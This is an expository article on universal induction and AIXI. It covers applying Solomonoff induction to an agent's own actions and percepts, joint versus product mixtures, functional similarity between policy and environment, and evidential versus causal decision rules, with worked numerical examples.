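# Solomonoff induction over an agent's own actions and percepts

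## What are Solomonoff induction and AIXI, and how does AIXI treat its own actions?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It assigns probabilities to the next symbol of a sequence by averaging over every computer program that could explain the sequence, giving shorter programs more weight. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a theoretical agent that uses a version of this predictor to choose actions. Neither can run exactly on a real computer. Researchers study them as ideals, to work out what learning and planning would look like with unlimited computation.

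Standard AIXI uses a form of Solomonoff induction to predict its percepts, and treats its own actions as inputs to those predictions. An agent could instead apply Solomonoff induction to its whole history of actions and percepts, and would then also have beliefs about what it will do.

### Predicting a sequence

Suppose that an unknown process P emits symbols one at a time, and that a forecaster has a list of candidate processes ν_1, ν_2 and so on. A Bayesian mixture gives each candidate a prior weight w_i and predicts with the weighted average

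Q(x) = Σ_i w_i ν_i(x),

where ν_i(x) is the probability that candidate i emits a string beginning with x. Once x has appeared, the candidate's weight becomes w_i ν_i(x) / Q(x), so good predictors gain at the expense of bad ones. Take two candidates, "always 1" and "a fair coin", at one half each. The string 111 has probability 1 under the first and 1/8 under the second. After seeing it, the mixture gives "always 1" a weight of 8/9 and predicts another 1 with probability 17/18. A single 0 would send "always 1" to zero for good. A process that is missing from the list has weight zero from the start and can never recover, which is a reason to make the list as long as possible.

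Solomonoff's list contains every computable process. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, builds the resulting *universal distribution* from a universal machine U, a computer that can imitate any other, fed with fair coin flips as its program:

ξ_U(x) = Σ_p 2^(−|p|).

Here p runs over the shortest inputs that make U print something starting with x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. A ten-bit program contributes 1/1024 and a twenty-bit program about a millionth. The sum gives more weight to simpler explanations, in line with Ockham's razor, but includes every explanation that still fits the data. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also write ξ_U in the mixture form above, Σ_i w_i ν_i(x), which agrees with the sum over programs up to a constant factor. The candidates ν_i are then all the *lower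 semicomputable semimeasures*.

A function is lower semicomputable if some program can print a rising series of lower bounds that converges to its value. The universal distribution has this property because one can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−|p|) to a running total whenever a program p is found to print x. The total never decreases, but one cannot tell at any stage how much is still to be added.

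A semimeasure is a probability distribution that may leak. It satisfies

ν(x) ≥ Σ_a ν(xa),

where a ranges over the possible next symbols, and ν gives the empty string at most 1. An ordinary probability measure would have equality throughout. If ν(x) is 1/2 while ν(x0) is 1/4 and ν(x1) is 1/8, then 1/8 has gone missing. The missing part belongs to programs that print x and then nothing more, whether because they halt or because they compute for ever in silence. Nobody can strike these programs off the list in advance, since no general method determines which programs define proper measures, as *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. Its authors discuss two readings of the gap, one as a chance that the sequence ends (for an agent, "death") and one as plain ignorance about what follows, and they know of no strong argument for the first. A third course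 is to rescale the surviving probabilities so that they sum to one, which in the example gives 2/3 and 1/3. This operation goes by the name of Solomonoff normalization.

ξ_U predicts well because of *dominance*. A distribution Q dominates P if there is a constant c > 0 such that Q(x) ≥ c·P(x) for every finite string x. Any mixture dominates each of its members, with the member's prior weight as the constant, because the other terms can only add to the sum. So ξ_U dominates every computable process, which limits how much worse it predicts than if it had known the true process beforehand. Leike gives a bound for a fixed infinite sequence generated by some program p: the universal predictor makes at most about 1.4·|p| errors over the whole sequence, or about 1,400 for a thousand-bit program. The bound depends on the choice of U through a constant, which can be large enough to make the guarantee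 useless over any realistic stretch of time.

Dominance also gives a stronger result than a count of errors. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem on the *merging of opinions*. If Q gives positive probability to every event to which P does, as dominance ensures, then with probability one under P, the forecasts of Q and P converge to each other as the data accumulate. They converge on all future events at once, including claims about the whole infinite sequence. Leike illustrates this with the hypothesis that all ravens are black. In a world where only black ravens will ever turn up, the mixture's credence in the hypothesis tends to 1, although at any time the data include only finitely many ravens.

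"With probability one under P" means that agreement is guaranteed only along the sequence P actually produces. If P emits only 1s, a dominating predictor learns to expect 1s, but its prediction of what would follow a 0 may stay as inaccurate as it was at the start. This hardly matters for a passive forecaster, since the 0 never comes, but an agent has to compare what would happen under actions it may never take.

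### Acting on predictions

The standard setting divides time into steps. At each step the agent takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history h is the alternating record of actions and percepts so far. For example, the agent might face a toy machine with two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 0.5 on every pull. The right lever gives 0 on its first pull and 1 on every pull after that. The actions are Left and Right, and each percept is just the reward.

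A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a|h) of each action a after history h, such as "always pull Left". An environment μ gives the probability μ(e|ha) of each percept e after the history and the latest action. For example, after a first pull of Right, the toy machine gives probability 1 to a payment of 0. Together, π and μ produce a distribution over histories, μ^π. The probability of a history is the product of the action and percept probabilities along it. If π picks each lever with probability 1/2, the history in which Left is pulled twice and pays 0.5 each time has probability 1/4.

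Agents of this kind maximize long-run reward, with later rewards counting for less. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and defines the return from time t as (1−γ)(r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …). The factor 1−γ keeps the return between 0 and 1. The value V^π_μ(h) is the expected return after history h when policy π acts in environment μ. With γ = 0.9, always pulling Left has value 0.5, and always pulling Right starting from a fresh machine has value 0.9.

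The action-value Q^π_μ(h, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a now and follows π afterwards. Value and action-value determine each other through the *Bellman equation*:

V^π_μ(h) = Σ_a π(a|h) Q^π_μ(h, a)

Q^π_μ(h, a) = Σ_e μ(e|ha) [(1−γ) r + γ V^π_μ(hae)]

In words, the value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the position it leads to. If an agent pulls Right once and Left ever after, the first pull gives a reward of 0 and leads to a position with value 0.5. Its action-value is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is less than the 0.5 from always pulling Left. If the agent instead acts optimally after the first pull, Right has action-value 0.9 and Left has 0.86. Which action is better now therefore depends on what the agent will do later. Replacing the average over π in the first equation with a maximum over actions gives the optimal values, V∗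 and Q∗.

For an agent with a policy, the restriction on merging concerns *off-path histories*, which the policy never, or almost never, produces. If an agent always pulls Left, every history with a Right in it is off-path. Leike proves that if a mixture of environments contains the true one, its estimate of the value of the agent's own policy converges to the truth along the history that occurs. He adds that no such result holds for actions the agent does not take.

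The two-lever machine shows how an error can persist. Suppose the agent considers only two hypotheses, the true one and one on which Right never pays. To find out which is true, it must pull Right twice and give up the certain 0.5 from Left each time. With γ = 0.9, the test is worthwhile only if the agent's credence in the true hypothesis is above roughly 19 per cent. Below that, the best plan given the agent's beliefs is to pull Left for ever. Every payment of 0.5 fits both hypotheses equally well, so the credence never changes. The agent estimates the value of its own policy correctly, but that policy earns 0.5 when another would earn 0.9.

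### AIXI and the separate channel for actions

AIXI is the agent that acts optimally in a universal mixture of environments. It cannot use ξ_U directly for this, since ξ_U is a distribution over complete strings and an environment has to respond to whatever action arrives. Hutter therefore defined a second mixture, the *chronological mixture*:

ξ_AI(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t) = Σ_ν w_ν ν(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t).

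The sum runs over all lower semicomputable environments ν, again with positive weights that favour the simple ones. The double bar separates what the mixture predicts, on its left, from what it receives as input, on its right. One can picture programs that read the actions from an extra tape. "Chronological" means a program may read actions only up to time t before it prints the percept for time t, so no percept depends on a later action. After history h, AIXI takes an action with the highest optimal action-value Q∗ under this mixture. It computes that value by looking ahead through a tree of possible futures, averaging over percepts and maximizing over its own actions.

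AIXI does not need a probability for its own next action in this calculation, and ξ_AI does not contain one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, warn that an environment in this sense is "not a joint probability distribution on actions and percepts". Suppose, for example, that ξ_AI gives the percepts so far a probability of 0.2. Appending an action without a new percept does not change this probability, whichever action it is. With two actions available, the two continuations sum to 0.4, more than the 0.2 they continue. A semimeasure does not allow such an increase, so ξ_AI is not a distribution over whole histories.

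The same separation applies to learning. After some history, the weight of an environment ν is its prior weight multiplied by ν(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t) and divided by the mixture's value for the same percepts and actions. An environment gains weight by predicting percepts well given the actions, and AIXI doesn't treat its choice of those actions as evidence. Suppose AIXI pulls Left a thousand times and, under one hypothesis, a copy of AIXI is at the next machine, out of sight. An onlooker could infer a good deal about what the copy is doing from the thousand pulls, but AIXI updates its weights only by how well each environment predicted the payments, given those pulls.

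### The objection from embedded agency

Leike thinks the assumption that an agent is separate from its environment is accurate for a program that plays chess, Go or a video game. He thinks it is often false, though, because a real agent is inside its environment, which carries out the agent's computations.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the point with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his mind without having to think about himself. Emmy plays real life, where she has no clearly defined input and output channels. The world is bigger than she is, so she cannot store a full model of it. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, and she can reason about herself and change herself. Her own actions are part of the world she is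 trying to understand. AIXI is like Alexei, a kind of agent that Demski and Garrabrant call "dualistic". Its decision procedure is even harder to compute than the environments it considers, so none of its hypotheses describes a world containing an exact AIXI.

The objection concerns how widely the theorems about AIXI apply, not whether they are true. It matters most when the agent's behaviour is informative about the rest of the world. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point to agents with a common origin, such as several AI systems built from one base model, and to agents that have independently arrived at similar solutions to a similar task. In both cases, one agent's actions are evidence about the others, but an agent that never treats its own actions as data cannot use that evidence.

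The remedy Wyeth and Hutter call the most obvious is to drop the separate channel and apply the universal distribution ξ_U to the whole history, both actions and percepts. Each hypothesis is then a program that produces the entire record. Meulemans and colleagues call such a hypothesis a "universe" and observe that it couples the agent's beliefs about itself with its beliefs about its surroundings, so evidence about either can change its beliefs about the other. The remedy solves only part of Emmy's problem, because the record still alternates neatly between actions and percepts, and a mixture over all programs is still far too large to fit inside any world it describes. Wyeth and Hutter found that the literature usually assumed the remedy would fail but had not proved it.

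## How does universal induction over both actions and percepts work?

When an agent applies Solomonoff induction to its whole history, each of its hypotheses is a universe λ in the sense of Meulemans and colleagues, a source of actions and percepts alike. The *joint predictor* is the Bayesian mixture over these universes,

ρ(h) = Σ_λ w(λ) λ(h),

where w(λ) is the prior weight of λ, and λ(h) is the probability that λ produces a history beginning with h. With Solomonoff's list of hypotheses and weights, ρ is the universal distribution ξ_U. A universal machine prints bits, so one must also fix a code that turns each action and percept into a string of bits, and the predictions depend on that code.

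The chain rule of probability splits ρ into one factor per symbol:

ρ(a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 …) = ρ(a_1) · ρ(e_1|a_1) · ρ(a_2|a_1e_1) · ρ(e_2|a_1e_1a_2) · …

The factors for actions make up the *self-model*, ρ(a|h), which gives the probability of the agent's next action. The factors for percepts make up the *percept model*, ρ(e|ha), which gives the probability of the next percept once the agent has acted. The self-model predicts the agent's behaviour but does not control it. For example, an agent may assign a probability of 0.9 to pulling the left lever next and then pull the right one.

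The percept model has to make predictions for every action the agent might consider, including those it is unlikely to take. But ρ(e|ha) is the ratio ρ(hae)/ρ(ha), which is undefined if ρ(ha) is zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require every finite history to have positive probability, a condition they call a "grain of uncertainty". Including one universe in which all actions and percepts are random is enough to meet this condition, and ξ_U includes such a universe.

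### How an action changes the weights

The weights follow Bayes' rule, as in any mixture. Since the record grows twice in each time step, once by an action and once by a percept, they change twice:

w(λ|ha) = w(λ|h) · λ(a|h) / ρ(a|h)

w(λ|hae) = w(λ|ha) · λ(e|ha) / ρ(e|ha)

The self-model averages the universes with the weights from before the action, and the percept model averages them with the weights from after it:

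ρ(a|h) = Σ_λ w(λ|h) λ(a|h)

ρ(e|ha) = Σ_λ w(λ|ha) λ(e|ha)

When the agent acts, any universe that gave the action a high probability gains weight. If that universe also predicts different percepts from the others, the forecast of the next percept shifts towards its prediction before that percept arrives. An action can therefore affect the forecast in two ways. Within a single universe, λ(e|ha) may depend on a, as when pulling a lever causes a payment. The action is also evidence about which universe is real.

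Suppose the agent and another player simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, and the agent's percept is the other player's choice. The agent considers two hypotheses, each with prior weight 1/2. Under both, the players choose independently of each other. Each player cooperates with probability 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under the second.

The self-model gives the agent's cooperation a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the agent does cooperate, the weight of the first hypothesis rises to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9, and that of the second falls to 0.1. The predicted chance that the other player cooperates is then

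0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If the agent defects, the two weights swap, and the prediction is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. A mixture that ignores actions as evidence keeps the weights at one half each and predicts 0.5 in both cases. Meulemans and colleagues use this example, with any small ε in place of 0.1, to show that mixing the environment halves of the universes with the original weights does not recover the percept model. The joint prediction after cooperation is 1 − 2ε(1 − ε), while the mixture of halves gives 1/2 for every ε.

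Neither player influences the other under either hypothesis. An agent that knew which hypothesis was true would predict 0.9 or 0.1 regardless of its own action. Its action is informative about the other player only because the agent is unsure which hypothesis is true, and whatever made it cooperative or uncooperative did the same to the other player. Meulemans and colleagues connect this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle, by which two things can be correlated without affecting each other if they share a cause.

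The agent then updates a second time, on the percept. If the agent cooperates and sees the other player cooperate, the weight of the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.9 after the action and to about 0.988 after the percept. If the other player defects instead, the weight falls from 0.9 back to 0.5, because the two observations cancel. If the agent ignored its actions and updated only on percepts, the weight would end at 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

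Surprising actions change the weights most. Suppose the agent at the two-lever machine gives 99 per cent credence to a universe in which the machine works and the agent pulls Left with probability 0.999. It gives the remaining 1 per cent to a universe in which Right never pays and the agent pulls at random. After a pull of Right, the second universe has about 83 per cent of the weight. The agent's estimate of what Right would pay therefore depends mostly on a hypothesis that started with 1 per cent credence.

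### Whether an agent should learn from its own actions

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, rejects this first update. He also mixes over programs that generate complete histories of actions and observations, but he changes the weights only when an observation arrives, so in the example his rule predicts 0.5. Ortega regards "learning from one's own actions" as a causal error. He argues that, from the agent's own point of view, an action is a choice that it imposes on the world. Causing an event can justify different conclusions than observing it. For example, a falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but not if you pushed the needle down yourself.

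Whether the objection applies to an action depends on how the agent chose it. If the agent tosses a coin that is independent of the other player, its cooperation is not evidence about that player, and the jump to 0.82 is a mistake. The mistake arises because neither hypothesis describes an agent that tosses coins. Suppose the list also included two universes with a coin-tossing agent, one for each kind of opponent. An action would not shift weight between these two universes, but both would gain weight relative to the original pair as the agent's record came to look random.

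If the other player is instead a copy that runs the same program on the same input, the agent's choice is good evidence about the copy's choice, and an agent that ignores this evidence will predict less accurately than it could. The reliability of updating on actions therefore depends on how accurately the hypotheses model the way the agent chooses. This accuracy is hard to achieve because the agent's choices depend in turn on its predictions.

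### Joint, product and chronological mixtures

An agent can predict its own actions without learning about the world from them. Self-AIXI, an agent that dates from 2023, does so by keeping two separate mixtures, one over policies and one over environments. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, describes it as a theoretical model of policy distillation, in which a system learns to predict the results of its own planning. If ζ is the mixture over policies π, with weights ω, and ψ is the mixture over environments ν, with weights w, the updates are

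ω(π|hae) = ω(π|h) · π(a|h) / ζ(a|h)

w(ν|hae) = w(ν|h) · ν(e|ha) / ψ(e|ha).

Actions change only the weights of policies, and percepts change only the weights of environments.

The two mixtures together make up a single distribution over histories, the *product mixture*. Wyeth and Hutter write it as

ξ_prod(h) = Σ_π Σ_ν ω(π) w(ν) ν^π(h),

with ω(π) = 2^(−K(π)) and w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K is the length of the shortest description. Multiplying the two weights amounts to assuming that the agent's policy and its environment are independent. The probability of a history under ν^π is also a product, of the action probabilities under π and the percept probabilities under ν. The double sum therefore factors:

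ξ_prod(h) = [Σ_π ω(π) π(a_1…a_t ‖ e_1…e_{t−1})] · [Σ_ν w(ν) ν(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t)].

The probability of the next percept is ξ_prod(hae) divided by ξ_prod(ha). The first bracket is the same in both and cancels, leaving only the second, which has the same form as AIXI's chronological mixture ξ_AI. The two agree up to a constant factor that accounts for different choices of weights or universal machine. The product mixture therefore adds a self-model to AIXI's beliefs and leaves its beliefs about percepts essentially unchanged.

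The joint mixture ξ_U dominates the product mixture. If one has rising lower bounds for the probabilities under π and under ν, their products are rising lower bounds for ν^π, so each ν^π is a lower semicomputable semimeasure over histories. The same is true of the weighted sum of them all. Hence ξ_prod is itself one of the hypotheses in ξ_U, with some prior weight c > 0, and

ξ_U(h) ≥ c · ξ_prod(h) for every history h.

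On a history of any length, the cumulative log loss of ξ_U exceeds that of the product mixture by at most log(1/c) bits. This bound holds for actions and percepts together but does not carry over to percepts alone, because the percept model of ξ_U fails to dominate ξ_AI on some action sequences that no program can generate.

Dominance comes from the length of the mixture's list of universes, not from the mixture being joint. The mixture of two universes in the cooperation example is joint, but it does not dominate the corresponding product mixture, which gives weight 1/4 to each of four pairs. In a long record where the agent nearly always cooperates and the other player nearly always defects, both universes predict far worse than a mismatched pair that the joint mixture leaves out.

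| | Joint mixture | Product mixture | Chronological mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each hypothesis describes | A whole universe | A policy and an environment, with independent weights | An environment |
| Gives the agent's next action a probability | Yes | Yes | No |
| An action changes the weights of | Universes | Policies only | Nothing |
| Other player cooperates, after the agent cooperates | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
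| Other player cooperates, after the agent defects | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The product mixture may also not dominate the joint one. Any universe λ can be factored into a policy and an environment, but these may be harder to compute than λ itself. The environment factor, λ(e|ha), is the ratio λ(hae)/λ(ha). A better lower bound on the denominator pushes the ratio down, so rising bounds on λ do not yield rising bounds on λ(e|ha). The environment factor of a lower semicomputable universe may therefore be missing from the list of lower semicomputable environments.

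Wyeth shows that machines avoid this obstacle if they have access to a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the output of machines that can themselves consult it. Such machines can compute both halves of their own joint distribution, and the joint and product mixtures then agree up to a constant factor. He concludes that the choice between them is here "essentially just an inductive bias".

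The two can agree, even though they give different answers in the table, because an environment can be any rule that maps actions to percepts, including the joint predictor's own percept model. In the example, that rule is an environment in which the other player cooperates with probability 0.82 if the agent does, and 0.18 if it does not. A product mixture that includes this rule can learn to make the same predictions, although it represents the link as an effect of the action and not as evidence. The product mixture in the table does not include the rule, so its prediction stays at 0.5.

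Meulemans and colleagues make a related point about an agent whose only hypothesis is that one rule. This agent has the same best policy as the joint agent, but it is certain about its environment. The joint agent is still unsure which universe it is in, so it could have a reason to explore.

Ortega's rule belongs to this family too. Wyeth and Hutter mention, as an aside, a mixture that takes the percept half of every joint hypothesis and updates the weights on percepts alone. It dominates both ξ_AI and the percept model of ξ_U, because ξ_U is one of the joint hypotheses and so its percept half is in the mixture. However, these percept halves may not be lower semicomputable. Ortega avoids this by admitting only generators whose step-by-step rules are lower semicomputable, which is a strictly smaller class.

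### Functional similarity

The joint predictor learns about its environment from its actions only if its prior links the two. Meulemans and colleagues measure the link for universes that are *fully supported*, meaning that every finite history has positive probability and none of the probability leaks away. A universe of this kind splits into exactly one policy π and one environment ν. Let w(π) be the total prior weight of all universes with policy π, and w(ν) the total weight of all those with environment ν. The *degree of functional similarity* is

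S(ν^π) = log [ w(ν^π) / (w(π) w(ν)) ].

S is zero if the prior gives the pair the same weight it would have under independence, positive if it gives the pair more, and negative if it gives the pair less. The average of S over the prior is the mutual information between policy and environment, which measures how much the agent would learn about one by learning the other. When S is zero for every universe, the prior is *decoupled*. The joint predictor then reduces to separate mixtures like those of Self-AIXI, and the agent behaves exactly as if it treated its actions as evidence only about its own policy.

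In the cooperation example, each universe has weight 1/2 and its two halves have weight 1/2 each, so S = log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit. Adding the two mismatched pairs at weight 0.1 each, and lowering the matched pairs to 0.4 each, reduces the mutual information to about 0.28 bits and the prediction after the agent cooperates from 0.82 to about 0.69. With all four pairs at 1/4, the mutual information is zero and the prediction is 0.5.

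The name suggests agents that resemble each other. Meulemans and colleagues are interested in this case, where policies share subroutines, so that "similar agents behave similarly in similar situations". They concede that the formula measures any coupling. A prior that paired a cooperative agent with an uncooperative opponent, and an uncooperative agent with a cooperative opponent, would also score 1 bit. The agent would then take its own cooperation as a sign that the other player will defect.

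A coupled prior can speed up learning. If λ is the true universe, the joint predictor's total expected loss over all time steps is at most −log₂ w(λ) bits. For a product mixture with weights w(π) and w(ν), the bound is −log₂(w(π)w(ν)) bits. The product bound minus the joint bound is S(λ). In the original example, the joint bound is 1 bit and the product bound is 2 bits. When S is negative, the joint predictor has the worse bound. With weights of 0.4 and 0.1, a mismatched universe has a bound of about 3.3 bits under the joint prior and 2 bits under the product.

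Both figures are upper limits, however, and Meulemans and colleagues note that some strongly coupled priors make the same predictions as their decoupled counterparts. They prove that the joint predictor's loss, averaged over universes according to the coupled prior, is never greater than the product mixture's. In the example, the joint predictor's average advantage is about 0.32 bits in the first round, and its total advantage approaches 1 bit as the rounds go on. This average assumes that universes occur with roughly the probabilities the coupled prior assigns them. The comparison also holds the universe fixed, but an agent that plans with a different predictor may act differently and so produce a different history.

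### Why a simplicity prior couples policy and environment

Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal agent would have a coupled prior, which the definition alone does not settle. Their theorem holds for any universal machine and any standard way of encoding programs, with or without an oracle, as long as the sets of actions and percepts are finite and have at least two members each. The main result is about the simplicity prior, restricted to fully supported universes whose policy and environment can each run on a machine of the same kind, and then rescaled to sum to one. On this class, no fixed pair of positive constants bounds the ratio w(ν^π)/(w(π)w(ν)) from below and above. For any number s, some policy and environment have a degree of functional similarity greater than s. The mutual information must therefore be positive, since it is zero only for a decoupled prior. A companion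 result shows that the prior remains coupled when universes without full support are included.

The proof relies on code reuse: a program for a whole universe can use the same code twice. Suppose a policy and another agent in the environment rely on the same function, which takes 1,000 bits to describe. Described separately, the policy and the environment each take about 1,000 bits. A program for the universe can state the function once and call it from both places, so it takes only about 1,000 bits, plus a little for the connections. Its prior weight is then near 2^(−1000), whereas treating the policy and the environment as independent would give about 2^(−2000). The degree of functional similarity is roughly 1,000 bits, and a longer shared function would make it larger.

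This estimate is not yet a proof, because the weight of a universe is a sum over all programs that produce the same behaviour, and some of them may be quite unlike the program with the shared function. Meulemans and colleagues deal with this by constructing policies and environments whose behaviour reveals the function they share. They then generalize the result to program templates with *identifiable subroutines*, where another program can work out what a subroutine does from the inputs and outputs of the whole. Both templates must have this property, so shared code that leaves no trace in behaviour does not count, and there must be infinitely many fully supported universes in which the templates share subroutines.

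The theorem is about the prior as a whole and sets no minimum similarity for a typical pair of agents. Some pairs must have negative similarity, because the prior and its decoupled counterpart both sum to one over all pairs, so extra weight on some pairs means less on others. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a lasting advantage in prediction. In Wyeth's setting with reflective oracles, the product mixture loses at most a constant number of bits to the joint mixture over any history, even for pairs whose similarity is far greater than that constant. But the theory sets no practical limit on the constant, so the joint predictor's advantage could last for as long as any real agent is likely to run.

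## Why does the agent need a decision rule, and which ones are available?

If the agent chose its actions only by sampling from its self-model, ρ(a|h), rewards would have no influence on what it does. A joint predictor gives a probability to every action the agent might take next, and it also predicts rewards, since they are part of the agent's percepts. But predicting a high reward for an action does not make that action more probable.

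The two-player example shows this if we give its outcomes the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. (Dividing these payoffs by 5 would bring them into the range from 0 to 1 without changing which action is better.) The self-model initially gives cooperation a probability of 0.5. It would still give 0.5 if the payoff for mutual cooperation were a million, because neither hypothesis connects the agent's behaviour with the payoffs.

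An agent that samples from its self-model will also probably repeat its first action, even though it had no reason for taking it. If it first draws cooperation and the other player cooperates as well, the weight of the first hypothesis rises to about 0.988, and the self-model then gives cooperation a probability of 0.89. If both defect, that probability falls to 0.11. Adding hypotheses in which the agent seeks reward does not solve the problem, because hypotheses gain weight by predicting the record well, not by predicting high payoffs, and at the start there is no record.

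One shortcut is to predict what the agent does in histories that turn out well, and then do that. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why this method, called goal-conditioned planning, fails in general. In the example, the only way to get 5 is to defect while the other player cooperates, so an agent that conditions on a reward of 5 will certainly defect and expect to receive 5. Yet its percept model gives only a 0.18 chance of 5 after defecting. By conditioning on the reward, the agent has assumed that the other player will cooperate, but choosing a goal can't make that happen.

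The agent therefore needs a separate rule that compares actions by their expected return. To define such a rule, we have to decide whether the action being considered counts as evidence about the world, and how the agent will choose its later actions.

### Evidential and causal rules

*Evidential decision theory* evaluates an action by what the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. It uses the percept model ρ(e|ha) as it stands. In the example, the other player cooperates with probability 0.82 if the agent cooperates and 0.18 if it defects, so the expected payoffs are

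cooperate: 0.82 × 3 + 0.18 × 0 = 2.46

defect: 0.18 × 5 + 0.82 × 1 = 1.72.

*Causal decision theory* evaluates an action by what it would bring about. It treats the action as an intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(a): one sets the action to a and cuts its links to whatever would otherwise have produced it. The action then reveals nothing about which hypothesis is true, and the other player cooperates with probability 0.5 in both cases:

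cooperate: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5

defect: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.

The evidential agent cooperates and the causal agent defects. The causal agent would defect whatever it believed about the other player. If q is the probability that the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 1 + 4q, which is always more. The evidential agent cooperates only if the chance that the other player's choice matches its own is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Under the weaker coupling from the previous section, where that chance was about 0.69, cooperation would be worth 2.08 and defection 2.23, so the evidential agent would defect too.

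Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, extend both rules to agents that act repeatedly. Their model has a hidden state that may influence both the agent's actions and its percepts. In a joint predictor, the unknown universe λ plays this role. They consider an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps and a deterministic policy π, and define the value of taking action a after history h by

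V^π(ha) = Σ_e P(e) · [r + V^π(hae)],

where r is the reward in percept e, V^π(hae) is the value of continuing with π, and nothing counts after step m. The rules differ in the percept probability P(e):

- Action-evidential: ρ(e|ha) = Σ_λ w(λ|ha) λ(e|ha)
- Causal: ρ(e|h, do(a)) = Σ_λ w(λ|h) λ(e|ha)
- Policy-evidential: ρ(e|h, π_{t:m}), the probability of e given that every action from now until step m agrees with π

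The first two formulas differ only in the weights. The action-evidential agent uses the weights after the action, and the causal agent uses the weights before it. In all three cases, the agent adopts a policy of taking the best action after every history, including histories it may never reach.

The policy-evidential rule counts the agent's whole plan as evidence. Suppose the two players meet twice and the agent plans to cooperate both times. An action-evidential agent updates only on its first action and predicts that the other player will cooperate in the first round with probability 0.82. A policy-evidential agent updates on its planned second action as well, which raises the probability to 0.89. It also updates on what it would do in situations that may never arise.

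Everitt and colleagues argue that their test rules out most policies by which such an agent might try to make rain unlikely by resolving to do something very improbable if it rains, because once it did rain, the improbable action would usually not be the best one. They also prove that causal decision theory has no separate policy version. Future interventions provide no evidence about the present, so intervening on the whole policy gives the same next-percept probabilities as intervening on the next action.

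Their causal rule suspends the update only for the action under consideration. Once an action is in the past, it counts as evidence in the weights w(λ|h), and the agent takes this into account when it plans. Over two rounds of the example, the formula gives a total of about 5.28 for cooperating first and defecting second, and 5.22 for defecting twice. Cooperating lowers the first-round payoff by 1.5 but raises the expected second-round payoff by about 1.56, because the agent will then expect a more cooperative opponent. This result is odd because the agent's first action has no effect on the opponent.

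Meulemans and colleagues instead describe the causal rule as updating weights on percepts and never on actions. Under this version the totals are 4.5 and 6, and the agent defects twice. Given the same weights, the two versions give the same result for a single decision. But to exclude the favorable evidence that its own action provides, a planner must keep treating that action as an intervention at every later step of the plan.

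### The dispute between the two rules

Defenders of the causal rule argue that an action under an agent's direct control should not change the agent's beliefs about things the action does not affect. Defenders of the evidential rule reply that if an action is more likely in some hidden states than in others, taking it gives the agent information about the hidden state, even if the action does not affect that state. Everitt and colleagues test the rules on some problems that seem to favour the causal rule and others that seem to favour the evidential rule.

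In Newcomb's problem, the agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and the opaque box contains $1 million if the forecast was that the agent would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the predictor errs 1 per cent of the time and the two forecasts are equally likely beforehand. Under the evidential rule, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. Under the causal rule, the figures are $500,000 and $501,000, because the choice cannot change the contents and taking both boxes always adds $1,000. The evidential agent would take one box even if the predictor were right only 50.1 per cent of the time. Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational. In a 2009 survey with 931 responses, 31.4 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 21.3 per cent favoured taking one.

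In a variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent may pay $300,000 before the prediction to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. The causal agent signs because the contract will cause the predictor to expect one box. The evidential agent will take one box anyway, so it does not sign and ends up $300,000 richer than the causal agent.

The toxoplasmosis problem favours the causal rule. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and has unpleasant side effects. The agent is holding a kitten it would enjoy petting. Infected people are more likely to pet kittens, so petting is evidence of infection, and the evidential agent refrains. The causal agent pets the kitten because petting does not cause infection. In a sequential version, the agent may first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. The policy-evidential agent knows it would not pet a kitten if it met one, so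 it concludes that it is probably healthy and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent has no such evidence until it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor.

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes one box | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
| Newcomb's problem with a contract | Does not sign, takes one box | Does not sign, takes one box | Signs, takes one box |
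| Toxoplasmosis | Does not pet | Does not pet | Pets |
| Toxoplasmosis with a doctor | Sees the doctor, does not pet | Skips the doctor, does not pet | Sees the doctor, pets |

Everitt and colleagues judge a decision rule by how much utility the agent ends up with. The agent gets more utility with the evidential rules in Newcomb's problem and with the causal rule in the toxoplasmosis problem, so Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither kind of rule is the final answer.

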